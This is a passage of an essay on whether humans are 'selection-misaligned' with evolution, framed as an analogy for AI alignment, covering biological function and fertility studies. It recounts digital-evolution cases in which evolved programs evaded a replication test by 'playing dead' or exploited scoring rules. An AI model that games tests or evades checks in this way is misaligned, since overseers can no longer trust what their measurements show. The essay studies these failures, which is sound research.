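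As evidence, he imagines a simulation that could predict the fitness of any genotype. Someone could use it to greatly compress a record of all the DNA that has ever existed, because the sequences that occur in living things are a small and partly predictable selection from all possible ones. Random sequences would not compress. This shows that selection produces order, but a process can produce order without having a utility function. For example, someone who knew how water runs over a landscape could also compress a map of its rivers.

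Cannell assigns fitness to genes rather than bodies, so he can accept that genes spread even when they harm their carriers. The mouse T-allele, for example, replicates successfully even though it is bad for mice. But genes in the same fly, such as Dox and Nmy, often do well at each other's expense, so "replicator fitness" gives a separate direction for each gene rather than one for the whole fly.

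He also points out that programmers use evolutionary algorithms to optimise things. In these programs, though, somebody writes a rule that scores the candidates, and the scores determine how many offspring each candidate gets. In nature, organisms live, die and reproduce first, and biologists work out their fitness from that afterwards. Tierra, which had no scoring rule, was like nature in this respect.

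TekhneMakre, Cannell's pseudonymous opponent, agrees that evolution optimises in the sense of narrowing down the possibilities, but denies that a direction of change amounts to a utility function, because it doesn't determine which long-run futures are better. People can want a flourishing civilisation to exist long after their deaths and plan to bring it about. An image generator reliably produces pictures, but it has no preferences about the long-run future, and neither does evolution.

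The games support TekhneMakre's view. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection always moves the population towards defection, but that is no reason to rank a future in which everyone defects above one in which everyone cooperates. Payoffs are lower when everyone defects. In rock-paper-scissors, no ranking of populations fits the direction of change. However, TekhneMakre's definition is stricter than it needs to be. The program that searches for chip layouts has no preferences about the future either, but it does have an objective function, which natural selection lacks.

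### In what sense selection optimises

Whether selection still counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Natural selection is something like a search, since it goes through many variants. But nothing in a population of wolves represents a rule for scoring wolves, so on a literal reading selection is not an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless describe evolution as selecting organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, though they say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

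In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of end points, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition doesn't require the system to represent an objective. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so does a computer finding the square root of 2 by repeated approximation.

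Selection often qualifies as an optimising process under Flint's definition too. With constant fitnesses, the population ends up consisting of the fittest type, and in the hawk–dove game it returns to an even mix after a disturbance. In the prisoner's dilemma it reliably reaches universal defection, which has the lowest mean payoff of any mix. The rock-paper-scissors cycle never settles, so it doesn't qualify. We have to work out the end point separately for each case, and it may be far from the highest fitness. A new mutation can also change the end point.

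In general, selection only favours the variants that do better than average in the current environment and among the current competitors. If the same variants stay ahead for a long time, many small steps in the same direction can add up to something like a search for a good design. This is roughly what happened with eyes, because light follows the same laws however many animals can see. If a trait becomes less useful as it spreads, as tree trunks do, the steps need not add up to an improvement.

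The misalignment argument is therefore right that natural selection has no aim, but this is because no rule ranks its outcomes, not because it "just happens". Selection has criteria, which can stay the same for millions of years. People who call humans misaligned with evolution could reply that a stable criterion is enough for their claim.

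## What misalignment requires

TekhneMakre moved towards this reply during his dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* He began by arguing that humans are misaligned with evolution, and he had not objected when others spoke of evolution's "utility function". By the end he had given up the word "misaligned", since humans can't work against the goals of something that has none. He still stood by most of his earlier comments because they described a relation that doesn't require evolution to have goals, though at first he had no name for that relation.

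### Conflicting goals and selection criteria

He eventually called this relation selection-misalignment, to distinguish it from values-misalignment.

Values-misalignment requires two agents. One makes the other, which then pursues a goal at the expense of its maker's goals. In the novel *Frankenstein*, for example, Victor Frankenstein hopes for a grateful creature, but the one he makes kills his brother, his friend and his bride.

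Selection-misalignment holds between a selection process and an agent. The process selects strongly for X and produces an agent that can plan and pursue goals in many situations, but the agent's goal is Y, not X. Pursuing Y usually brought about X under the conditions in which the process operated, but it may not under new ones. If it doesn't, an agent that is very good at getting Y can do a lot of damage to X.

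The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a much simpler case, which the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed in 1986. Some ocean bacteria need surroundings without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that respond to the earth's magnetic field and direct them down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. If somebody holds a bar magnet near them, they follow it upwards and die. Selection presumably favoured the magnets because they led the bacteria away from oxygen, but the bacteria follow a magnetic field wherever it leads. Bacteria don't plan, so they don't meet TekhneMakre's definition, but their case has the same structure, and the only goals involved are those of the person with the magnet.

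TekhneMakre wondered whether AI researchers already had a term for this in "inner misalignment". Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the match between a training process's objective and the objective of an optimiser it produces. This is close to what TekhneMakre needed, but it applies only if the process has an objective, and TekhneMakre's term also had to cover processes with only a selection criterion.

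### General evolution and the human lineage

TekhneMakre also thinks that people use "evolution" for two different things. One, which he calls general evolution, is the tendency for any patterns that make themselves more common to predominate, whether they are genes, organisms or ideas. The other, a lineage evolution, is the history that produced one particular species. Human evolution in this sense runs from the first living thing through each of our ancestor species to us, leaving out the branches that led elsewhere. He argues that at every step, human evolution promoted genes that built organisms good at making those genes more common in the next generation.

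He applies selection-misalignment to humans and the evolution of their lineage. He doesn't think it makes much sense to apply it to general evolution, which he calls "so weak". Earlier in the dialogue, he said that nearly all the optimisation that designed humans came from the human lineage.

If people one day replaced their bodies with computer programs that copied themselves in large numbers, and human DNA disappeared, this would be a complete failure by the criterion that operated in the human lineage. In terms of general evolution, one pattern would have become rare and another common, as has happened many times before. No future in which something spreads could count as a departure from general evolution. General evolution also can't explain why humans have one set of desires rather than another, since any desires that spread would have fitted it equally well.

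The forum comment's claim that there tends to be more of whatever keeps making itself is almost TekhneMakre's definition of general evolution, and nobody can be misaligned with evolution in that sense. The comment is also right that nobody can be values-misaligned with natural selection, because natural selection is not an agent. But neither point is a reason to deny that a long history of selection for one thing could produce an agent that pursues another. The third step of the misalignment argument, that misalignment needs an aim that can be missed, is true only of values-misalignment. Selection-misalignment needs a criterion, and selection has criteria, as shown in the last section.

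### Failing and not trying

Cannell does not accept that the reasons for an organism's failure matter. He suggests that one could, in principle, measure the alignment of two optimisers as the dot product of their utility functions. This means scoring every possible outcome with both functions, multiplying the two scores for each outcome and adding up the products. For example, there might be three possible outcomes, which the first optimiser scores 1, 0 and −1. If the second gives the same scores, the total is 2. If it gives the opposite scores, the total is −2, and if it scores them 1, −2 and 1, the total is zero.

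This is a reasonable measure for two agents with known preferences, but it needs a function for each side, and natural selection has no rule that ranks its outcomes. Cannell himself thinks nobody can measure alignment with evolution directly, because what the brain pursues is so complicated, so he proposes looking at results. If the world that brains have shaped scores high on fitness, any misalignment was small. ("Are humans an example?" examines how humans score.) On this approach, dying young and choosing not to reproduce count equally as failures, though of different organs.

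TekhneMakre replies that the difference shows what the individual is trying to do. His test is whether the individual would obviously have reproduced more if it had been trying to. A salmon that dies on its way upstream leaves no offspring, but trying harder to have offspring would probably not have saved it. The bacteria near the bar magnet would have lived if they had followed a lack of oxygen instead of a magnetic field, so they do worse on this test.

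An agent can pursue something good and get bad results, or the reverse. An agent that doesn't care about X may still produce a lot of it as long as Y happens to lead to X, and an agent devoted to X may fail through bad luck. Cannell's measure is better for judging what has happened so far. Knowing what an agent pursues is more useful for predicting what it will do in new conditions, which is why people in AI safety are interested in the question.

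Still, TekhneMakre's definition is easy to meet. A wolf chases deer because it is hungry, and it has no idea that it has genes. The definition excludes wolves because they are not general planners, but a planner could easily be like the wolf, pursuing something other than X that reliably produces X. Cannell adds that a brain running on 20 watts has to rely on such substitutes because it can't work out how every action will affect its genes. Pursuing a substitute may then be the best available way to get X. So besides showing that an agent pursues something other than X, one needs to know how much this reduces X, and under what conditions.

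### Standards that nobody set

Biologists and doctors routinely apply standards that nobody chose. A heart that can't pump blood is a failing heart, although no one intended hearts to pump. This is a reply to a defender of the misalignment argument who might object that nothing can fall short of a criterion unless somebody chose it. The defender might point out that a river that dries up before it reaches the sea has not done anything wrong, and that a thermostat's setting is a standard only because somebody chose it.

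Many philosophers explain this by the history of selection. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts make noise as well as pumping blood, but we don't have hearts because they make noise.

Wright's formula was too broad. He later conceded a counterexample in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps him from letting go. His hand conducts electricity because it is on the pole, and it stays on the pole because it conducts electricity, but conducting electricity is not the function of his grip. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, reports a similar case from Christopher Boorse. A man's obesity keeps him from exercising, and his lack of exercise keeps him obese, but it would be strange to say that the function of his obesity is to prevent exercise.

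Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by requiring a history of selection. Neander defines an organ's proper function as what organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype. On this selected-effect account, a heart too damaged to pump blood can still have the function of pumping it, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. The account also distinguishes hearts, which exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, from rivers like the Rhine, which have no such history.

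Dretske imagined a junkyard storm that happens to assemble a replica of his old car, identical except that the needle of its fuel gauge never moves. Dretske thinks it would be wrong to call the gauge broken, tempting as that is, since it was neither designed by a person nor selected to show anything.

A standard can also stop applying over time. Selection favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flying, but a penguin's flippers aren't malfunctioning when they can't lift it off the ground. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines functions. If they are right, anyone who says that evolution selected humans for X should also say when.

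Robert Cummins rejects the selected-effect account and argues that an organ's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the organism, regardless of its history. On his view, a heart that can't pump lacks that function rather than malfunctioning. Sober reports the common objection that this theory allows too many functions. The heart contributes to the body's capacity to weigh 70 kilograms, but that isn't what it is for. Critics of the selected-effect account point out that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century, without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is offering a theoretical definition, not describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People could likewise recognise water long before they knew its chemistry.

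The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) reports a more recent criticism, which relates to the games in the last section. Joshua Christie and colleagues argue that selected-effect accounts neglect traits whose value depends on how common they are. For example, some bacteria cycle between making a toxin and not making it. Selection favours the toxin at one point in the cycle and opposes it at another, so the history of selection doesn't settle whether a bacterium ought to make it. Samir Okasha replies that the problem may be less serious if most such processes settle at a stable equilibrium. Either way, selection supplies a usable standard only if what it favours stays the same for a while.

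One might also object that standards of this sort describe history and create no obligations. Defenders of the selected-effect account mostly agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may all accept that a statement about a thing's function doesn't by itself imply that anybody ought to do anything. A surgeon repairs a heart because the patient wants to live, not because ancestral hearts pumped. A vasectomy removes the capacity that selection favoured the sperm ducts for, and it has failed if they recover that capacity. Somebody can therefore be selection-misaligned without having a reason to change. This is a good answer to anyone who uses "misaligned" as a reproach, but the standard can still describe a mismatch and help predict what will happen next.

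Selection-misalignment also differs from malfunction, because an agent can be selection-misaligned even if all its parts work properly. A heart that can't pump has malfunctioned, since it no longer does what ancestral hearts did. But the bacteria's magnets work exactly as they always have, and the bacteria die because somebody has changed the magnetic field. Functions show that a standard can exist without an aim, but they give no reason to think an agent that pursues something else is defective.

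### What was the selection for?

Dretske noticed a difficulty in his own example. The magnets' function could be described equally well as leading the bacteria away from oxygen, in which case the bar magnet causes an error, or as following the local magnetic field, in which case there is no error. If there is no fact about what selection was for, there is no fact about selection-misalignment either.

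Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* helps with part of this problem. He illustrates it with a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a container with four levels, whose platforms have wide holes at the top and narrower ones further down. It holds balls of different sizes and colours, and after it is shaken, the smallest are at the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy has selected green balls, but it has selected them for being small. One could check this by adding a small red ball, which would fall to the bottom, and a large green one, which would not.

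A trait can even spread in this way when it is harmful. Sober imagines zebras that are either fast or slow and either resistant or vulnerable to a disease, with these fitnesses:

| | Resistant | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 1 |

A zebra is better off resistant, whether it is fast or slow. But if, for genetic reasons, every zebra is either fast and vulnerable or slow and resistant, selection can only act on the difference between a fitness of 3 for the first type and 2 for the second. If the two types start out equally common and breed true, the vulnerable zebras make up 60 per cent of the next generation. Speed and vulnerability occur in the same animals, so they have the same fitness, but the selection was for speed, and the zebras survive in spite of their vulnerability.

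The philosopher Jerry Fodor used frogs to argue that natural selection can't always support this distinction. A frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Suppose that the only such things in its natural habitat are flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally useful, so Fodor thought that we could describe the frog's detector either way. A frog that snaps at a moving lead pellet makes a mistake if its detector is for flies, but not if it is for small, dark, moving things.

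In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used this to argue against natural selection as an explanation of traits. A breeder can select for one of two traits that always occur together, because the breeder has one of them in mind. Natural selection involves no mind, so they concluded that there is generally no fact about which of the two traits was selected for.

The usual reply is that "selection for" is about causes, and causes don't require a mind. The toy has no intentions, but it sorts balls by size, not colour. The heart's pumping and thumping always went together in our ancestors, but only the pumping kept them alive. Today a silent pump can keep a patient alive, but a recording of a heartbeat can't. Fodor pressed the objection with properties that nothing could separate, such as having three sides and having three angles in a polygon. The Stanford Encyclopedia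 of Philosophy answers that properties with different effects can play different roles in selection, while properties with exactly the same effects are arguably one property under two descriptions.

This reply defeats the general attack on selection, since selection does favour traits for some of their effects and not others. But it doesn't settle what the frog's detector is for. The frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped cause the selection, unlike the heart's noise, which was a side effect. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes Sober's distinction as the basis of the most common reply to the indeterminacy problem, and notes that Goode and Griffiths attacked that use of it in a famous paper.

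Neander gives an example with a longer chain of causes, in which a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. It is then better nourished, resists disease, escapes predators and attracts mates. All of these effects help the gene to spread, so selection is for all of them.

Philosophers have proposed various ways of choosing one link in such a chain. Neander observes that a frog's visual system can't respond to how nutritious something is, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. She concludes that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combines both properties and says the frog represents small, dark, moving *food*. Daniel Dennett thinks cases like this have no definite answer and that this isn't a problem.

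Whether someone counts as misaligned can depend on which link in the causal chain we say selection was for. Suppose, to simplify, that a liking for sweetness spread because it made our ancestors eat ripe fruit, which gave them energy, which helped them have more children. A woman who likes sweet things has a diet drink. If selection was for tasting sweet things, she is pursuing what it was for. If it was for getting energy, she is failing to get it, because the drink contains almost none. If it was for spreading genes, she is pursuing something else even when she eats ripe fruit.

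These links do at least have a non-arbitrary order. In her theory of perception, Neander points out that a visual system responds to objects by responding to light, not the other way round. Similarly, selection favoured the taste for sweetness because it led to energy, and energy because it led to children. People who call humans misaligned with evolution usually put X at the far end of the chain, and they have a reason to, since selection would stop favouring a taste for sweet food if that food stopped leading to more descendants.

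But choosing the far end also makes half of their claim trivial. A heritable trait is selected for only if it helps its carriers, or the genes behind it, leave more descendants. "Evolution selected them for spreading their genes" would therefore be true of any evolved agent, and the only open question would be whether the agent pursues that too. Both halves of a claim about a nearer link, such as energy, could be false, so the claim takes more evidence to establish and is more informative if true. Selection-misalignment is well defined once X is specified, but two people who choose different links can disagree about whether the same agent is misaligned without either being wrong about the facts.

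### When selection misses its designer's aim

A selection process can also be misaligned with a person who set it up for a purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of experiments in which evolving programs surprised the researchers who ran them.

One example comes from Charles Ofria, a developer of Avida, the system that rewards programs with extra processor time for performing calculations. He wanted to study how digital organisms become robust to harmful mutations, without increases in their replication rate complicating the results. He had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it, so the replication rates in the population should never have risen.

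Replication rates stayed constant at first, then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating on those inputs, so the test recorded them as slow, but they replicated quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but it required no intention to deceive. Some mutants happened to halt on those inputs, and the system deleted competitors that tested as fast.

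Ofria then varied the test inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and the survivors could later replicate faster in the normal environment. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

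Ofria wanted to keep replication from speeding up, but his procedure favoured organisms that replicated quickly in the normal environment and slowly in the test. Natural selection was working normally, and the organisms had no goals. The misalignment was between what he wanted and what his procedure selected for. The AI researchers' definitions of alignment apply straightforwardly here because a person had an intention that the procedure failed to meet.

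In other cases the researcher wrote the scoring rule directly. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving over land, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over, because a falling tower briefly moves fast. Sims solved this by letting creatures fall before he started measuring.

Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they meant to. They chose their stories from 90 that researchers sent in after a call for surprising ones, so the collection can't show how often this happens, though it does show that it can happen easily.

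In another of the stories, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that networks could not inherit the answer. But some networks scored well while ignoring nearly everything they sensed. The experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately, and these networks alternated between eating and not eating.

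The scoring rule rewarded eating food and leaving poison. The researchers had hoped this would require learning, but it didn't, so the rule failed to capture their aim. The networks also didn't reliably do what the rule rewarded. Their habit of alternating between eating and leaving matched the rule only in the order the experimenters used. If food and poison came in random order and equally often, alternating would be right only about half the time.

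There are therefore two places where things can go wrong. One gap lies between a designer's aim and the selection criterion, and the other between the selection criterion and what the product pursues. (Most of the products here are too simple to pursue anything, but what they do can depart from the criterion in the same way.)

| Case | Designer's aim | Selection criterion | What the product does |
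|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | Moving over land by their own effort | Average speed over ten seconds | Falls over |
| Ofria's first cheats | No increase in replication rate | Fast normally, slow in the test | Halts on the old test inputs |
| Food and poison | Learning what is edible | Eating food and leaving poison | Alternates |
| Bacteria with magnets | None | Avoiding oxygen | Follows the magnetic field |

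Sims's towers show only the gap between aim and criterion, because his rule rewarded falling over. The food-and-poison networks show both gaps. So do Ofria's first cheats, because halting on the old inputs no longer got them through the test once he varied the inputs. Values-misalignment occurs when a designer and a product both have goals and those goals conflict, and either gap can cause it.

The remedies also differ. Sims could close his gap by measuring something closer to what he wanted. Even a perfect criterion leaves the other gap open if some simpler behaviour satisfies it throughout selection. Ellefsen and his colleagues dealt with this by presenting the objects in random order, so that alternating no longer earned a good score. This works only for coincidences that somebody notices, or that happen to break down during selection.

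Evolution in the wild has no designer, so it can't have a gap between a designer's aim and the selection criterion. The forum comment is right about that. But evolution can produce organisms that follow something other than what selection favoured them for, and it does so wherever the two coincide for long enough. For generations, the bacteria's ancestors reached mud without oxygen by following the Earth's magnetic field. Until someone used a bar magnet to change the field's direction, a bacterium that could distinguish that direction from the way to the mud would have gained nothing by it.

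## Are humans an example?

Contraception may have affected humans in the way the bar magnet affected the bacteria. For most of our history sexual desire led to children. Now it often doesn't, but people still follow it. If they are pursuing something other than descendants, they meet TekhneMakre's definition of selection-misalignment. How much this matters depends on how many fewer descendants they have as a result.

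### Eight billion people

Cannell thinks any misalignment has barely reduced humans' evolutionary success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he sets the expected success of a typical great ape species at 1 and estimates that humans score more than 10,000. This is plausible if success means population size. There are about eight billion people, and every other great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members, which is one ten-thousandth of that.

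He adds in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that for roughly the last 10,000 years people have reshaped the world mostly to suit their own desires, not to spread their genes, and that the human population has still grown enormously. He concludes that any misalignment was small.

Cannell also looks for species that failed. If intelligent animals tended to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants that died out when they were most capable, and nobody has found any. This is weak evidence, though. As a commenter replied, there would also be no ruins if such intelligence hardly ever evolves, whatever becomes of the species that have it. Cannell also concedes that humans could not have observed their own early failure, because they wouldn't be here.

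A species' large population is also weak evidence of what its members pursue. Another commenter suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and thought only cattle outdo humans by this measure. Cattle owe their success to people who breed them for food, so it isn't evidence that their desires are unusually well suited to spreading their genes.

TekhneMakre makes a similar point about humans. People develop technology for many reasons, and the power it gives them temporarily produces more copies of human DNA. An intelligent species would have sought that power for almost any goal, so its goal can't be inferred from the extra copies. He says the way to find out is to look at what people do when they are free to choose. Cannell objects that "temporary" assumes the conclusion, since the number of copies hasn't collapsed and only what has already happened counts as evidence.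 TekhneMakre replies that people have already stated their intentions, and that those statements are evidence of what they intend. He is right about this, although people often fail to do what they say they will.

### Numbers and shares

TekhneMakre's main objection is that Cannell counts the wrong thing. Selection within a species favours genes that gain share, and a gene can become more numerous while losing share. Suppose one type grows from 50 to 80 members while the other grows from 50 to 120. The first type has gained 30 members, but its share of the population has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. The mean fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. If both types keep growing at these rates, the first will have about 520 members after five generations, roughly ten times as many as it started with, but will make up only 12 per cent of the population.

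Cannell replies that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because humans are a success by any reasonable one. Another commenter objects that judging success by share leads to absurd results, since a gene that reduced a population from a million to ten while spreading to everyone left would get a perfect score. TekhneMakre accepts that selection can spread such a gene. In his example, gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less, and gene B does the reverse. A spreads and B disappears, even if A drives the species extinct.

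Cannell answers that selection also operates on larger groups and whole species, and that a gene like A is a handicap at those levels. That is true, and it may explain some of organisms' defences against selfish genes. But TekhneMakre thinks that selection between species did very little to shape humans compared with selection among genes within our ancestors' populations.

The two of them are measuring different things. A gene's share of the gene pool shows what selection favours within a species. It can't show how the species is doing, because human genes always make up 100 per cent of the human gene pool. Population size does show that, but selection within the species doesn't favour a larger population as such. So there could be eight billion people even if most of them did far less for their own genes than they could.

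Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggests a standard that doesn't depend on genes. In her view, natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist. That includes things that copy themselves, but also ideas that people remember, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By this standard humans look promising, because they may survive for a very long time and spread to other stars, though she sees a large chance that they will destroy themselves first.

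The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that selection works on relative fitness and that no term in the Price equation rewards a larger total population. If both types in the example had doubled from 50 to 100, there would be twice as many individuals, but both relative fitnesses would be 1 and the covariance between fitness and type would be zero, so the equation would show no selection.

The objection is decisive if Grace means natural selection in the biologists' sense, but she says she may not. Her broader version has the same problem as general evolution, because everything that exists today, including rocks, has passed its test so far. It is also unsurprising that humans try to survive, since even a species that cared only about making music would have to stay alive to make it.

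### If people were trying

To judge what individuals pursue, TekhneMakre asked whether they would obviously have reproduced more if they had been trying to. He thinks many people would have. Few men are very interested in donating sperm, for example, although a man with two children who had another twenty through a sperm bank would have eleven times as many, without having to raise the others. Many couples also use contraception although they could easily bring up another child.

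If every man tried to donate sperm, most would gain little, because the number of women who want a donor is limited. This doesn't affect the test, because selection acts on how one individual does given what the others are doing, and at present most men don't donate.

Cannell replies that some people do optimise strongly for spreading their genes. Some men go to great lengths to father children by donating sperm for little or no money, and a few have committed crimes to do so. He also mentions Elon Musk, who has many children, apparently without consciously aiming for a large number. TekhneMakre accepts most of the prolific donors as examples, but not Musk, and asks how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried. He takes the exceptions as evidence that something in humans keeps track of how many offspring they have. Such people are still rare, and TekhneMakre says he would be revolted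 if all of humanity were copies of himself, though that would be the best possible outcome for his genes.

Nate Soares makes the same point with two imaginary offers. In the first, somebody offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that does what the enjoyment evolved to do, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but with better foresight. If you worry that potential partners will find you dull, they will also make you just attractive enough to compensate. In the second, somebody offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A person who cared only about genetic fitness would accept both offers. Soares expects most people to refuse the first and find the second abhorrent.

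The second offer is a poor test. A strong aversion to being killed is good for one's genes in nearly every real situation, so even an animal whose desires closely matched its fitness would probably refuse. The first offer is a better test because people who accept it lose only the enjoyment, so anyone who refuses it values the enjoyment for itself.

Few biologists would find this surprising. Before the 1980s, researchers often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, but mainly as a convenient simplification. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, explicitly rejected this model as a description of how minds make decisions. They proposed that animals and humans have many separate psychological mechanisms that respond to things like food, mates and kin, which tended to correlate with fitness in the past.

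Cannell sees these mechanisms as the substitutes that a 20-watt brain needs to spread its genes well. Soares partly agrees, saying that there is probably no small change to human psychology that would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have produced it. But that reasoning works only for conditions that lasted long enough for selection to act. An urge to visit sperm banks would have been useless to our ancestors, and selection has had only a few generations to favour it since sperm banks appeared.

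The answer also depends on what counts as a copy of a gene. Soares asks whether parents who love their children would stop loving them if the children moved to silicon bodies and left their genomes behind. Presumably most wouldn't. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that such cases don't show that people don't care about spreading their genes, because selection never favoured DNA molecules as such. An organism could easily put several extra copies of its genome into every cell, and it would have far more DNA but no more offspring. Selection depends on whether new individuals inherit the organism's traits, and many people do want to pass on some of their traits.

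This is right about extra DNA in the cell, but it doesn't settle the case of the silicon children. All our ancestors passed on their traits by passing on DNA. As a commenter on Cannell's post pointed out, the history of evolution therefore fits a criterion that counts only physical DNA, one that also counts DNA in accurate simulations, one that counts anything that does the same job as DNA, and any number of others. If humans abandoned DNA, they would score zero on the first criterion but might score very high on some of the others, and nothing in the past determines which criterion is the true one.

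Cannell himself hopes that people will one day separate what they do from the spread of genes, since the alternative is to "be fruitful and multiply, forever". TekhneMakre sees this hope as a good example of misalignment. Cannell replies that he wants to leave biological evolution behind, not evolution in general. But leaving biological evolution behind would count as a failure by the criterion that shaped human desires.

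### Do small families pay off later?

A better defence of people with few children is that having fewer children might lead to more descendants. The ornithologist David Lack made this argument about birds. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, he proposed that selection adjusts the number of eggs in a clutch to the largest number of young the parents can, on average, feed.

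Suppose that each child's chance of growing up is 100 per cent minus 10 percentage points for every child in the family. Parents of eight then raise an average of 1.6 children to adulthood (8 × 0.2), the same as parents of two (2 × 0.8). Parents of five raise the most, an average of 2.5, so a couple who stopped at five would be passing on their genes as well as they could, even though they might look as if they weren't trying to.

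Something like this did happen in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used parish registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland to follow families over three generations. The law required clergymen to keep accurate records of births and deaths. The study found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced.

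In rich countries today, nearly all children survive, so small families would have to increase the number of later descendants in some way other than improving survival. One proposal is that parents with few children can give each of them more education and money, which eventually leads to more descendants. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this in Sweden, using a sample of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, together with their parents and all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. By then some members of the sample had great-great-grandchildren.

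Counting descendants is awkward in such a study, because many of them haven't finished having children and some are still babies. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by how closely the descendant was related to the original person (½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild, ⅛ for a great-grandchild and so on) and added up the results. For example, if a woman had three grandchildren who could each expect one more child and two great-grandchildren who could each expect 1.8, her score would be

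3 × ¼ × 1 + 2 × ⅛ × 1.8 = 1.2

The score is the expected number of future times that her living descendants will pass on her genes.

Small families did bring worldly success. People from families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower than people from families of one or two, after adjustment for social class, the mother's age and other circumstances at birth. They were also less likely to go to university. The advantage of a small family was largest in well-off households, and much of it persisted among grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

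But the richer descendants didn't have more children of their own. Neither small families nor high social position increased the descendants' reproductive success, and the number of children a person had strongly predicted that person's long-term reproductive success. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that having few children reduced the total number of long-term descendants.

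The study can't show what would have happened if particular couples had had more children, since families of different sizes differ in ways that nobody recorded. It also covers only a few generations in a peaceful country that was getting richer, and inherited wealth might matter more in a famine. Still, it followed people for long enough to be a fair test of the proposal, and it did not find the predicted benefit.

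Similarly, a 1995 study in New Mexico by Kaplan, Lancaster and two others found that men from small families did not achieve greater fitness than men from large ones. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) cites it as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness.

The 2002 paper also offers an explanation. Among hunter-gatherers, wealth was mostly food. Well-nourished women conceived more easily, so a good food supply led to more children without anyone planning it. People also evolved to invest in their own and their children's skills when the returns were high. In a modern economy, education pays very well, and wealth can take the form of money or land, which don't make the body more fertile. So people spend longer in education, look longer for a suitable partner and spend more on each child. Kaplan and colleagues tested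 parts of this explanation with American survey data and found a good deal of support, but they warn that the tests are not definitive, in part because they did some of the analyses before formulating the hypotheses.

If they are right, the pattern closely resembles the bacteria's. Investing in skills used to lead to more descendants, and people still do it although it now often leads to fewer. Contraception helps them limit their families, but on this account it isn't the main reason they want to. Researchers disagree on the causes. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists Kaplan's theory next to a simpler one, in which modern contraception separated sex from reproduction and selection has not caught up. Low fertility isn't adaptive under either theory.

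Some people have smaller families than they wanted. Kaplan and colleagues think that fertility below replacement level occurs largely among more educated people, many of whom delay having children and then can no longer have as many as they wanted. TekhneMakre's test shouldn't treat a woman who tried and failed to have a second child at 42 as if she hadn't tried. But wanting two children is still very different from wanting as many descendants as possible. Even if everybody had the number of children they wanted, most families would be far smaller than they could be.

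### Several desires at once

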